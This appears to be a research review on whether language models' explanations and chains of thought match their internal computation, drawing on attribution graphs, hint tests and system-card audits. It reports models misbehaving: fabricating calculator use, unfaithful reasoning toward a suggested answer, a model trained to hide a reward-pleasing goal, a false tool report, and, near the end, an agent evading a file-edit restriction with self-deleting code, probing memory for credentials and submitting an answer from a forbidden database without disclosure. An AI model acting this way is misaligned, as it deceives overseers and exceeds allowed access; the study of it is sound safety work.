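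On the circle that repeats every 10, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees. The number 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. These angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, the position of 5. The full turn drops out, so the last digit is right even without a record of the carry. The circle that repeats every 100 would give 95 by itself, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error would change the answer.

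To test whether the helix mattered, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then put the right number's vector into the model. This raised the score of the right answer by 8.34. Using the fitted helix instead of the real vector raised it by 7.21, so the helix contains most of what the model needs for addition. They could not isolate the step that turns the helices for the two numbers into the helix for their sum.

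Ameisen and colleagues see their features as rough and precise versions of this rotation, although some, such as a feature for numbers that start with 95, don't fit a repeating pattern. Whether rules or rotations are the better description remains open, but this matters little for checking Haiku's explanation, because in both accounts the model works out the last digit and the size in parallel, with no step that carries a 1 from the ones to the tens. These studies used other models, so they support the Haiku trace only indirectly.

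### How the explanation compares

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9 for the tens. It might have used a different method in this conversation from the one it used on "calc: 36+59=". The researchers therefore traced 95 in the longer prompt too, and found the same features for the numbers, the lookup step and the sum. We can compare these with each step of the explanation:

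| Step in the explanation | Counterpart in the graph |
|---|---|
| 6 + 9 = 15 | Partial: a lookup feature leads to "the sum ends in 5" |
| Carry the 1 | None found |
| 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | None found; the size path estimates the whole sum |
| The answer is 95 | The size and last-digit paths combine |

The explanation also leaves out the size path, which does much of the work.

It is less clear whether Haiku's reply was a report of its own method at all. It followed a request for one, and it was in the first person and the past tense. But if the model was imitating explanations in its training text, the reply may in effect have been an answer to "How does one do this sum?", and it is a correct answer to that question.

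The published trace can't settle this because it covers how the model produced 95, not how it produced the explanation. Tracing the word "carried" in the explanation might help. If it led back to features for teaching arithmetic rather than the features that produced 95, the explanation would look more like a standard lesson than a report of how the model got its answer.

In either case, someone who takes the reply as a report of Haiku's computation will misunderstand how it adds. It seems fair to call the explanation unfaithful, but calling it dishonest would require evidence that the model could have given the right account and withheld it. Nothing in this experiment suggests that.

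### Could the graph have missed a carry?

The graph shows no carry, but one could still be in an error node or in a feature that pruning removed. The lookup feature also contains enough information to produce a carry, because adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 always carries a 1. A later part of the model could use that to raise the tens digit.

The interventions on Haiku don't rule this out. 6 + 9, 9 + 9 and 6 + 6 all carry a 1, so the school method would also have kept the 9 in the tens place if the model had added 9 or 6 to itself. The journal experiment has the same problem, because the researchers replaced one pair of digits that carries with another pair that also carries.

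A better test would replace "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" with "ends in 2 plus ends in 3". Both pairs give a last digit of 5, but only the first carries. The answer should fall to 85 if the tens digit depends on a carry from the lookup feature, and stay at 95 if the tens digit depends on the size path.

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They had found largely separate sets of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds of an answer, which is closer to the school method than Haiku's size estimate is. Starting from 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activations of the units neurons with those from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 carries a 1. If the units neurons passed on the carry, the answer should have become 582. Instead, the probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582.

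In that model, the units neurons mostly changed the units digit without passing on a carry. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that a separate mechanism handles carries. They identified the neurons using only sums without carries, so their search could easily have missed such a mechanism.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for carries directly in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model. Simple classifiers could detect the carries in the model's activations. Dalton then tried to change a carry from 0 to 1, or the reverse, in sums where this should change exactly one digit of the answer. The most successful method Dalton reports produced the predicted answer in 12.5 percent of 64 test pairs. Another method, which replaced activations with those from a second sum, never produced the predicted answer.

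Dalton's results fit two possibilities. A classifier might work out the carry from information about the digits, even if the model never uses a carry. Or the model might use carries in a form that these interventions could not reach.

There is therefore good evidence that Haiku has a size path and a last-digit path that can produce 95 without a carry, but only weak evidence that no carry exists anywhere in the model. If someone found a carry, Haiku's explanation would match more of its computation but would still leave out the size path.

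### Training models to describe their own computations

If models describe carrying because they learned to explain and to calculate separately, training that compares their explanations with their calculations might make the explanations more accurate. Two studies from 2025 tried versions of this, but neither asked a model how it adds.

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o random preferences by fine-tuning it on 5,000 choices made by 100 imaginary people. One person, Macbeth, chose between flats according to five attributes, such as ceiling height, each with a random weight. The training examples included the choices but not the weights.

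The researchers then asked the model how much weight it gave each attribute and compared its reports with the weights they had inferred from its new choices. The correlation was 0.54, against 0.10 for reports from the model before fine-tuning, so common sense can't explain most of the accuracy. When they also trained the model on correct reports for half of the imaginary people, the correlation for the other half rose to 0.74, which increased the variance explained from about 29 to 55 percent.

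The training also helped with preferences that the researchers had not instilled. For new kinds of choice, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71.

These weights describe which options the model prefers, and different computations could produce the same preferences, just as the school method and Haiku's method both produce 95. Plunkett and colleagues also don't claim that the model introspects to find the weights. Training it to make certain choices may also have taught it to give matching reports.

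Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, came closer to testing reports about mechanisms. They fine-tuned "explainer" models to predict the results of interpretability experiments. In one task, they replaced some of a model's activations on one sentence (about Paris, for example) with activations from another (about Rome). The explainer had to predict whether the model's answer would change, and to what. In another task, it had to predict how removing a hint would affect the model's answer to a multiple-choice question.

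The table gives the percentage of predictions that were exactly right when the model under study was Qwen3-8B:

| Explainer | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no explanation training | 5.0 | 8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 83.4 |

Most of the improvement on replaced activations came from training, since a different model could learn to make many of the same predictions. Qwen3-8B was still better than Llama at explaining Qwen3-8B, which Li and colleagues attribute to its privileged access to its own internals.

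"Privileged access" may be too strong a term. In a third task, the explainers described features of Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B itself scored about 76 out of 100 as an explainer, two close relatives scored about 77, and Qwen3-8B scored 70. An explainer may therefore only need internal representations similar to those of the model it explains. In the two tasks about internals, the researchers also fed the relevant activation into the explainer, so it didn't have to find that information itself.

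The correct answers in this kind of training come from interpretability methods, so a model can learn the methods' mistakes. If researchers used attribution graphs to teach Haiku how it adds, it might learn to say that it looked up 6 + 9 and estimated the size of the sum. But if the graphs had missed a carry, it would learn to leave out the carry. Li and colleagues say that people should always check such self-descriptions against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

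## Worked example: written reasoning that does and does not match the computation

Haiku described its method of addition after it had answered. Lindsey and colleagues also traced three chains of thought that Haiku wrote before answering, and found that one matched its computation and two did not.

### Three chains of thought

In the first case, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64. In the other two, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly. In the third case, the user also claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and gotten 4.

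| Problem | Written reasoning | Computation in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of 0.64 | The square root is 0.8 | The model computes the square root of 64 |
| Cosine of 23,423 | A calculator gave the value | The model appears to guess |
| Cosine of 23,423, with 4 as the suggested answer | The cosine is 0.8, and 5 times 0.8 is 4 | The model divides 4 by 5 to get 0.8 |

The first chain is faithful. The graph contains the calculation that the text describes, apart from the position of the decimal point.

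In the second case, the claim about a calculator must be false, because Haiku didn't have one. Lindsey and colleagues call this "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for the truth. They found no sign of a real calculation in the graph but can't rule one out, because the method misses much of what the model does.

They also suggest that the model may have made an informed guess. The cosine of a random angle is above 0.9 or below −0.9 about 29 percent of the time, but between −0.1 and 0.1 only about 6 percent of the time. A model that had learned this could favour certain digits without calculating anything. One could look for a hidden calculation by asking for the cosines of many large numbers and checking whether the answers are more accurate than such guesses.

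The third problem required the model to multiply the cosine by 5. Someone solving it in the normal order would find the cosine first and then multiply. Haiku started from the suggested answer of 4 and worked out which cosine would lead to it:

$$5 \times \cos(23423) = 4 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \cos(23423) = 4/5 = 0.8$$

In the graph, the 4 comes from the user's suggestion. The 5 comes partly from the prompt and partly from the model's own words, "Multiplying this by 5". Lindsey and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, because the model chose its steps to reach the answer the user had suggested.

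A reader could not have detected this from the number 0.8, because the cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8. A model that had done the calculation could have written the same digit. Five times 0.755 is about 3.8, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes the suggested answer as incorrect.

### Testing the backward path

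Lindsey and colleagues inhibited each group of features on the backward path in the original model. Each time, the groups further along the path became less active. Inhibiting the "4 / 5 → 0.8" group or the "say 8" group made the model less likely to write an 8, and inhibiting the groups for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" also moved the output away from 0.8.

As in the Dallas example, swapping features would be stronger evidence than inhibiting them. If the researchers replaced the "4" features with "3" features, the model should write 0.6.

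In a similar test, the researchers varied the suggested answer in the prompts for the third case and the square root case. In the third case, the chain of thought consistently ended at whatever answer the user suggested. In the square root case, the model always computed the square root of 64 as 8 and reached the right answer, although it sometimes second-guessed itself on the way.

This test is enough to show that the suggestion determined the answer, and anyone with access to the model could run it without a graph. The graph also shows where the suggestion entered the reasoning. The model chose a cosine that would make the multiplication give 4, rather than inventing one and then multiplying incorrectly to reach 4. Someone who checked only the multiplication would therefore find no error.

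The graph doesn't show why the model attended to the suggestion, because the method takes attention patterns as given. Lindsey and colleagues also acknowledge that the examples are somewhat artificial and that they had a clear idea of what they would find. An auditor who didn't already suspect that the suggested answer had influenced the model would have a harder job.

### How often models leave out a hint

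Three examples can't show how common this behaviour is. To estimate that, researchers ask a model the same questions with and without a hint, find the cases where the hint changed the answer, and check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

Barez and colleagues describe an early version of this test from 2023, in which Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong. Their chains of thought justified the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent on a set of tasks.

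Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six types of hint to questions from MMLU and GPQA, two standard multiple-choice tests. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent, according to Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*. Written reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. When reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints more, the model still mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

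Young ran a larger test based on the same six types of hint, with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a randomly chosen wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model gave the hinted answer with the hint but not without it. This happened 10,276 times for the five types of hint that add text to the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each chain of thought openly relied on the hint.

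| What the hint claimed | Influenced answers | Share that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags in the prompt list this as the correct answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| This answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

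The overall rate was 69.7 percent. It ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently better.

Young's acknowledgment rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 percent, almost twice the 39 percent from the 2025 study. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the model itself may have changed between the studies. We therefore can't conclude from the two figures that reasoning has become more faithful.

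The rates also depend heavily on how researchers score the chains. Young's second method, which accepted any chain that contained certain keywords and sent the rest to a panel of three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6 percent. For the professor hint, it gave 97.3 percent, while scoring by Claude Sonnet 4 gave 53.9 percent. The difference probably arises because a chain can mention the professor without stating that the model relied on the professor's opinion.

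Models were much less likely to mention a hint in their final response than in their reasoning. A keyword search found mentions of hints in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning and 28.6 percent of the final responses. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but a response may also omit the hint because it is short and leaves out most of the reasoning. In either case, a user who sees only the response will usually not learn about the hint.

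All these rates come from tests with planted hints, so they are a poor guide to everyday use. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for similar behaviour without planted hints. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered "Yes" to a question comparing the release dates of two films, then "Yes" again when the researchers reversed the comparison, and gave an argument each time. The rate of such rationalisation ranged from 0.04 to 13 percent across models.

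Behavioural tests can cover thousands of cases, but reading graphs is too slow for that. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours. At three hours per graph, reading just one graph for each of Young's 10,276 cases would take one person about 15 years of full-time work.

But researchers can only vary influences they have thought of, and some mismatches can't be seen in the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues point out that hint tests can detect a hidden bias and careful reading can detect an inconsistent step, but that finding a hidden shortcut requires looking inside the model. Haiku's explanation of addition, for example, was coherent and led to the right answer, so nothing in the text would have made a reader suspicious.

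### Does leaving out a hint make a chain unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful, since every chain of thought must leave something out.

In hint tests on three small models, at least 80 percent of the influenced chains did not mention the hint. One of the follow-up tests on those chains replaced the whole chain with three dots. If the answer changed, the chain had mattered. The answer changed for more than 20 percent of the chains in many settings, and for 60 percent in one.

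They also sampled 128 responses to each question to test whether more attempts would produce a mention of the hint. When the hint was attributed to a Stanford professor, the chance that at least one of 16 responses from Google's Gemma 3 4B would mention it was nearly 90 percent. For the other two models, the chance stayed below 50 percent. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in tags or in black squares beside the suggested option. Gemma's result suggests it could have reported the professor's influence, but a user normally sees only one response, which may well not mention the hint.

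Their most interesting test separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. It can do so directly, or it can change the chain of thought, which then changes the answer. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given prompt $x$ and chain $c$. With $x_h$ as the prompt with the hint and $c_h$ as the chain the model writes for it, the two effects are

$$\text{direct} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

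Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.1 when the prompt has no hint and the chain of thought was written without one. Adding the hint to the prompt but keeping that chain raises the probability to 0.3, so the direct effect is 0.2. Using the prompt without the hint, but with the chain the model wrote when the hint was present, gives 0.6, so the indirect effect is 0.5. In this invented example, more of the hint's influence passes through the written reasoning.

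For the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero in all three small models, even though the chains didn't mention the hint. The direct effect was generally larger for hints in tags, and the indirect effect was generally larger for black squares. The chains therefore often did more than justify a decision the model had already made. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes a similar argument.

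However, a chain can affect the answer and still misrepresent the computation. If someone copied Haiku's chain about the cosine into a prompt with no suggested answer, the model would probably read the 0.8, multiply it by 5 and answer 4. The chain would then have a large indirect effect, but its claim about the cosine would still be misleading.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting a hint doesn't make every step in a chain of thought false. But if the hint determined the answer, a reader who doesn't know about it will misunderstand why the model gave that answer. The omission seems serious enough to call the chain unfaithful as an explanation of the answer.

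Their figures are also somewhat uncertain because the model they used to detect mentions of hints was unreliable. Only 36 percent of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31 percent of all real mentions. They repeated the first two tests using only chains that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions didn't change.

### When models compute as they write

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, provide better evidence that chains of thought can be faithful, because they looked at when each intermediate value appeared inside the model. They gave nine open models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", with three worked examples to show how to write out the steps. Here, the model has to calculate B (5) before it can calculate A (6).

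The researchers trained a separate probe for each variable at each layer and token position. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a value from a model's activations. If a probe could predict the value of A from activations before the chain of thought began, the model might have already computed the answer.

Before Qwen2.5-7B started writing its chain of thought, the best probes were right about A only 17.9 percent of the time and about B 50.5 percent. While the model was writing, the best probes for both variables were more than 97 percent accurate, and the values became readable shortly before the model wrote them.

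The results for the other models were similar. Before the chain, accuracy for A was exactly 17.8 percent in five of the nine, which a probe would probably score by always guessing the most common value. Accuracy for B reached 67.4 percent in one model, so some models may do part of the first step early.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Kudo and colleagues also replaced some of the model's activations with activations from a problem that had a different answer. When they replaced activations in the relevant part of the chain, the model often gave the other problem's answer. Replacing activations in the problem statement had a limited effect. Each step relied mostly on the latest equation that contained the value it needed, as we would expect if the model was following its own working.

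The study is narrower than its title suggests. The problems were synthetic, the worked examples dictated the format, and nothing in the prompt suggested a wrong answer. Kudo and colleagues also chose not to study how the model's state before the chain influences what it writes. That influence was the problem in Haiku's third case. The final 4 may have followed from the written 0.8 as they describe, but the 0.8 came from the user's suggestion.

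In other models, the answer does often seem to be determined before the chain of thought starts. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found this with similar probes in models trained to follow instructions. Kudo and colleagues argue that an earlier version of that paper doesn't contradict their own work. The probe predicted the answer easily in tasks such as sports questions, which a model may be able to answer from memory, but did poorly on a logic task that needed several steps.

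This is consistent with earlier behavioural evidence. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues added mistakes to chains of thought and paraphrased them to see whether the answers changed. Models relied heavily on the chain for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others.

A model can also retain information about a hint while it writes about something else. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, trained probes to identify the hinted option in reasoning chains that never mentioned the hint. In one experiment on Qwen-3-8B, where the hint was attributed to an expert, the probes' accuracy was 99 percent at the start of the chain, close to the 25 percent expected by chance in the middle, and 95 percent at the end. The model may have returned to the hint as it prepared to answer. This doesn't prove that it used the hint,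 since accuracy was also high when the model rejected the hinted answer.

Mirtaheri and Belkin could also partly predict whether a hint would change the model's answer before the model wrote anything. Their probes scored between 65 and 82 percent on a measure where guessing scores 50 and perfect prediction scores 100. The outcome was therefore related to the model's state before it began writing, but not fully settled by then.

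In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein looked for features that make chain-of-thought prompting useful. They gave school maths problems to two Pythia models, with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. One version of each prompt included three worked solutions, and the other had only the question. They used sparse autoencoders to find features in each version, then moved features from the run with worked solutions into the run without them.

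This change made the correct answer more likely in the larger model. In one setting, moving two features raised the answer's log-probability by more than 3.2, which is about a 25-fold increase in probability if the logarithm is natural. In the smaller model, the change had no reliable benefit and often made the correct answer less likely.

In the larger model, features chosen at random often worked better than the features that differed most between the two runs. The researchers conclude that the useful information is spread across many features. That may be true, but it also means the experiment can't link the improvement to particular steps of reasoning.

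The intervention also covered only one early layer, at the final token. Since only one of the prompts contained worked solutions, the effect may have come from those examples rather than from any reasoning the model wrote. The study suggests that chain-of-thought prompting changes what happens inside the larger model, but it doesn't show whether the written steps match the computation.

Kudo and colleagues' evidence is more useful for deciding when to trust a chain of thought. Their problems were too hard for the models to solve reliably before writing, but each step was easy. The same was probably true of Haiku's square root problem. For the cosine, the model could not do a step that its explanation required, so it had to invent a value or take one from somewhere else. A chain of thought is therefore especially suspect when it includes a step the model can't do without a tool, even if the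 surrounding arithmetic is correct.

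## Looking for motives and errors a model does not report

A careful reader can find a wrong step in a chain of thought, but a model may also have a motive that it never writes down and conceals when asked. Marks and colleagues (2025) built a test case by training a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a goal and keep it secret. Lindsey and colleagues then traced how that goal affected the model's answers.

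### A motive the model learned to hide

The goal involved reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. The language model learns to write responses that score well. For example, if a reward model gives higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, the language model may start adding chocolate to every recipe.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of training. The model was first trained on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Marks and colleagues then trained it to act on 47 of those biases and hide that it was doing so.

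The remaining biases served as a test. The model had read about them but had not been trained to act on them. It still began to act on them more often, which suggests that it had learned a general strategy of pleasing reward models in addition to 47 separate habits.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a CLT with 10 million features on this model, using only pretraining text, which included the documents about the fictional study but no chats. One of the CLT's features was active almost only on passages about the study or the biases it described.

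The researchers then tested the feature on 100 short questions and statements. When they added the labels that mark a chat between a human and an assistant, the feature was active on all 100. Without the labels, it was active only on a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, and one of the biases concerns poems. Five other features that seemed related to the biases were active on 19 to 100 percent of the prompts with labels and at most 3 percent of those without.

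Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the biases had become part of the Assistant, the character the model plays in chats. The CLT can't have learned this link from its own training text, which contained no chats. But because chats were unfamiliar input for the CLT, a feature may respond to them for reasons its label doesn't capture. Running the same feature on a copy of the model from before the second stage of training would show whether that stage created the link.

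If a feature is active in every chat, including those where the model does nothing unusual, its activity alone can't show whether it influenced a particular answer, even if its label is right.

### Tracing the motive through three answers

Lindsey and colleagues computed attribution graphs for three answers that showed the biases. In the first, a user asked for a one-line poem. The model wrote it, then added an unrequested verse, beginning "And now", about the pleasure of writing poems.

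In the graph for the word "And", features for the chat format and for AI activated the bias features. The bias features and features for poetry then activated features for adding to a finished text, and these promoted "And now".

In another chat, a user asked for the top law schools. After listing them, the model usually reminded the user either to call 9-1-1 if they witnessed a crime or to vote. The graph had a similar structure, with law features instead of poetry features. In a third chat, the user asked for the best ingredient for a soup, and the model answered "Chocolate".

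The researchers inhibited the bias features in each case:

| Behaviour | Directly trained? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra verse after a poem | No | about 48% | about 12% |
| Reminder to call 9-1-1 | No | 42% | 6% |
| Reminder to vote | Yes | 56% | 0% |
| Soup ingredient | Yes | "Chocolate" | "vegetables" |

The law school figures come from 50 sampled responses, so mentions of 9-1-1 fell from 21 to 3. Nobody had trained the model to write the extra verse or mention 9-1-1, so these results are good evidence that the bias features represent something more general than a set of trained habits. An equally strong push on other features that are active in chats would be a useful comparison, since it might also disrupt the model's tendency to add things to finished answers.

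In the soup case, inhibiting the bias features changed the answer, but the graph showed only a weak path from those features to "Chocolate". Stronger paths came from ordinary cooking features, such as one for herbs and aromatics, which promoted "Chocolate" directly. The model had apparently learned to mention chocolate in any recipe, and the hidden goal added a little to that habit. Someone who saw only the intervention result might miss the habit and conclude that the hidden goal explained the answer. Training that removed the goal might then leave the habit in place.

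### What the researchers knew beforehand

Lindsey and colleagues knew the goal and which prompts would bring it out. They had also trained the CLT on the documents that described the biases. A real auditor may have none of these advantages, so the experiment shows only that the method can trace a motive that is already known.

As evidence of how much the documents matter, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite earlier work in which Bricken and colleagues asked AI agents to investigate the same model. The agents succeeded when they had a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the model's own training data, but failed when the SAE's training data lacked the invented documents. An SAE trained on those documents may help partly by retrieving the incriminating text. In a real case, there may be no document that describes the motive so clearly.

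Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with an SAE trained only on generic text. This SAE gave the agents features for individual biases, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of a reward-model bias. They also tried the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a new tool that describes a model's activations in ordinary sentences.

An NLA consists of two language models. One turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the text alone. Training reduces the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

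$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2$$

If the text leaves out something important, the reconstruction $\hat{h}(z)$ gets worse, so training favours descriptions that include what the activation contains. The NLAs in the study recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations. Unlike an SAE, an NLA doesn't need a separate feature for each concept.

Agents with an NLA could identify the hidden goal without access to the model's training data. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the NLA to the response, and found descriptions that mentioned known biases of reward models.

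Prior knowledge still helped the researchers, who trained this NLA on a layer just before the middle of the model, where Lindsey and colleagues had found a bias feature. The output of NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor who didn't know where to look might have chosen the later layer and missed the connection to reward models.

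Agents that could run a plain text search on only the pretraining data usually found the Oxford documents quickly, and the NLA gave them no further advantage. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they expected bad behaviour to come from the later stages of training and mostly looked there.

### A tool result that the model changed

Anthropic has also used attribution graphs on production models. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic reports graphs for two puzzling behaviours. The graphs used features from weakly causal crosscoders, which are related to CLTs but differ from them, so the measurements of how well CLT graphs predict the effects of interventions may not apply.

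The first behaviour came up in automated tests. When a tool returned a wrong or surprising result, Opus 4.6 sometimes told the user that the tool had returned the expected one. In one test, a user gave the model a simple arithmetic problem and asked it to use a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported that the tool had returned 491.

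Although the number was right, the report was false and would have misled anyone who needed to know whether the tool worked. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model's instructions stated that users couldn't see the tool's output but also told the model to report results accurately.

Features for bugs and deception were active in the transcript, so Anthropic's researchers suspected that the model was deceiving the user on purpose. The attribution graph suggested another explanation. It contained two competing paths to the answer:

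- One path came from the tool's output, through a feature for "ends in 92".
- The other came from the user's question, through a feature for "ends in 91". The model had worked out the answer while reading the question, before it called the tool.

The path from the question had more influence. Anthropic concluded that the model had used its own earlier calculation instead of the tool's result, and that this did not require an intention to deceive.

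Deception features did become active, but only on tokens after the corrected answer. The researchers applied an activation oracle, an early version of the NLA component that writes descriptions, to the token after "491". The oracle described a response that was about to deceive the user. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it produced replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic interprets these results to mean that the model recognised the discrepancy only after writing the wrong report.

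The order of events is reasonable evidence against a plan to deceive, but it isn't conclusive, because the features may not cover every form such a plan could take. The graph explains where the digits came from better than it explains why the model falsely presented them as the tool's result. It also doesn't explain why the model didn't correct itself once it had, on Anthropic's interpretation, recognised the discrepancy.

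The evidence for the graph is weaker than the evidence for the Dallas example or the hidden-goal model, because neither account of the case reports an intervention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present the graph as a check on their NLA, whose descriptions suggested the same mechanism. The agreement between the two interpretability tools is useful, but it does not show what happens when the mechanism changes.

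One test would be to inhibit the "ends in 91" feature on the user's question and see whether the model reports 492. Another test, which needs no access to the model's internals, would be to give the model problems that are too hard for it to solve before it calls the tool. If the graph is right, the model should usually report the tool's wrong result, because it has no answer of its own to report instead.

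### A wrong answer learned in training

The second graph concerned what Anthropic calls "answer thrashing", in which the model switches back and forth between two answers. In one case from training, Opus 4.6 had to find the area $S$ of a triangle. Its working was correct:

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}S = -12 \quad\Rightarrow\quad S = 24$$

But the model kept writing 48. It wrote that this was an accident, then that a demon had possessed it, and finally gave 48 as its answer.

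The cause was an error in the training data. The answer key listed 48 for this problem, so training had rewarded the model more for that answer. Anthropic often saw answer thrashing on problems with incorrect keys, but did not see this kind of distressed reasoning in ordinary pilot use.

The graph traced "48" back to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model was still reading the problem. The activation oracle, applied to a token in the problem, described a well-known geometry question whose standard answer was 48. Both results suggest that the model had memorised the answer and that the memorised answer competed with its working.

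This conclusion has better support than the one about the tool result, because the error in the answer key is a fact about the training data and doesn't depend on how anyone labels a feature. The error doesn't prove that the "say 48" feature carried the memory, and the card doesn't report an intervention on this graph either. If the graph is right, inhibiting the feature should make the model settle on 24.

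The model's written reasoning didn't identify the cause, and the remark about a demon doesn't explain it. But anyone who read the transcript could see that something other than the working had produced 48. That made the reasoning more informative than in the tool case, where the false report of the tool's output contained no such clue.

Anthropic also found that SAE features for panic, frustration and embarrassment about mistakes were active in some of these episodes. The panic feature was active in many other long chains of thought that expressed no distress. Anthropic estimates that the panic feature was active for relevant reasons in about 0.5 percent of all reinforcement learning episodes. Such a feature can also be active when a model reads about a panicking character, so its activity isn't enough to show that the model itself was distressed.

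The same audit solved another problem without a graph. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages, such as Russian in reply to a user who mentioned drinking vodka. The activation oracle's output mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the model still answered in Russian when they changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language. For this kind of error, finding the data that caused it may be more useful than tracing every step inside the model.

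### What later audits used

Attribution graphs are less prominent in the later system cards. The methods section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, lists SAE features, vectors for emotions and personality traits, activation steering, and activation verbalizers (previously called activation oracles). It does not list attribution graphs, although the researchers sometimes used gradients to estimate which SAE features had affected an output.

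Activation steering means adding a vector to the residual stream to strengthen or weaken a concept, then measuring how the model's behaviour changes. It can directly test whether the concept affects the behaviour, but the result may be hard to interpret. In one session, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials it needed to finish a task and tried to extract them from another program's memory. Weakening and strengthening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" both reduced this behaviour, though one might expect only weakening to do so if the feature promoted it.

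When the feature was weakened, the model did the task by ordinary means and didn't consider searching for credentials. When it was strengthened, the model more often flagged the task as unsafe and refused. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative judgement of it. A researcher who had tried only one direction, or counted only how often the behaviour occurred, would have missed this.

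Two other cases bear more directly on hidden motives, because an early version of Mythos Preview appeared to cover up what it had done. In one, the model got around a restriction on editing files by injecting code into a configuration file, and it designed the code to delete itself afterwards. Its comment in the code gave an innocent reason, to keep later file comparisons clean. As the model ran the deletion, features for strategic manipulation were active and the activation verbalizer's output described a "cleanup to avoid detection".

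Those results are a good reason to distrust the comment, but they don't show why the model deleted the code. Anthropic accepts that the stated reason is technically plausible, and that reason and an unreported one could both have contributed to the deletion. A graph might have shown which contributed more, as one did for the two sources of "Chocolate".

In the other case, the model accidentally saw the answer to its task in a database it had been told not to read, then submitted that answer without disclosing its source. It also widened the range of uncertainty around the answer. It wrote in its reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so its motive was visible in the chain of thought but not in the final answer. The internal tools mainly added evidence about timing. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search that exposed the answer, which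 supports the view that it saw the answer by accident.

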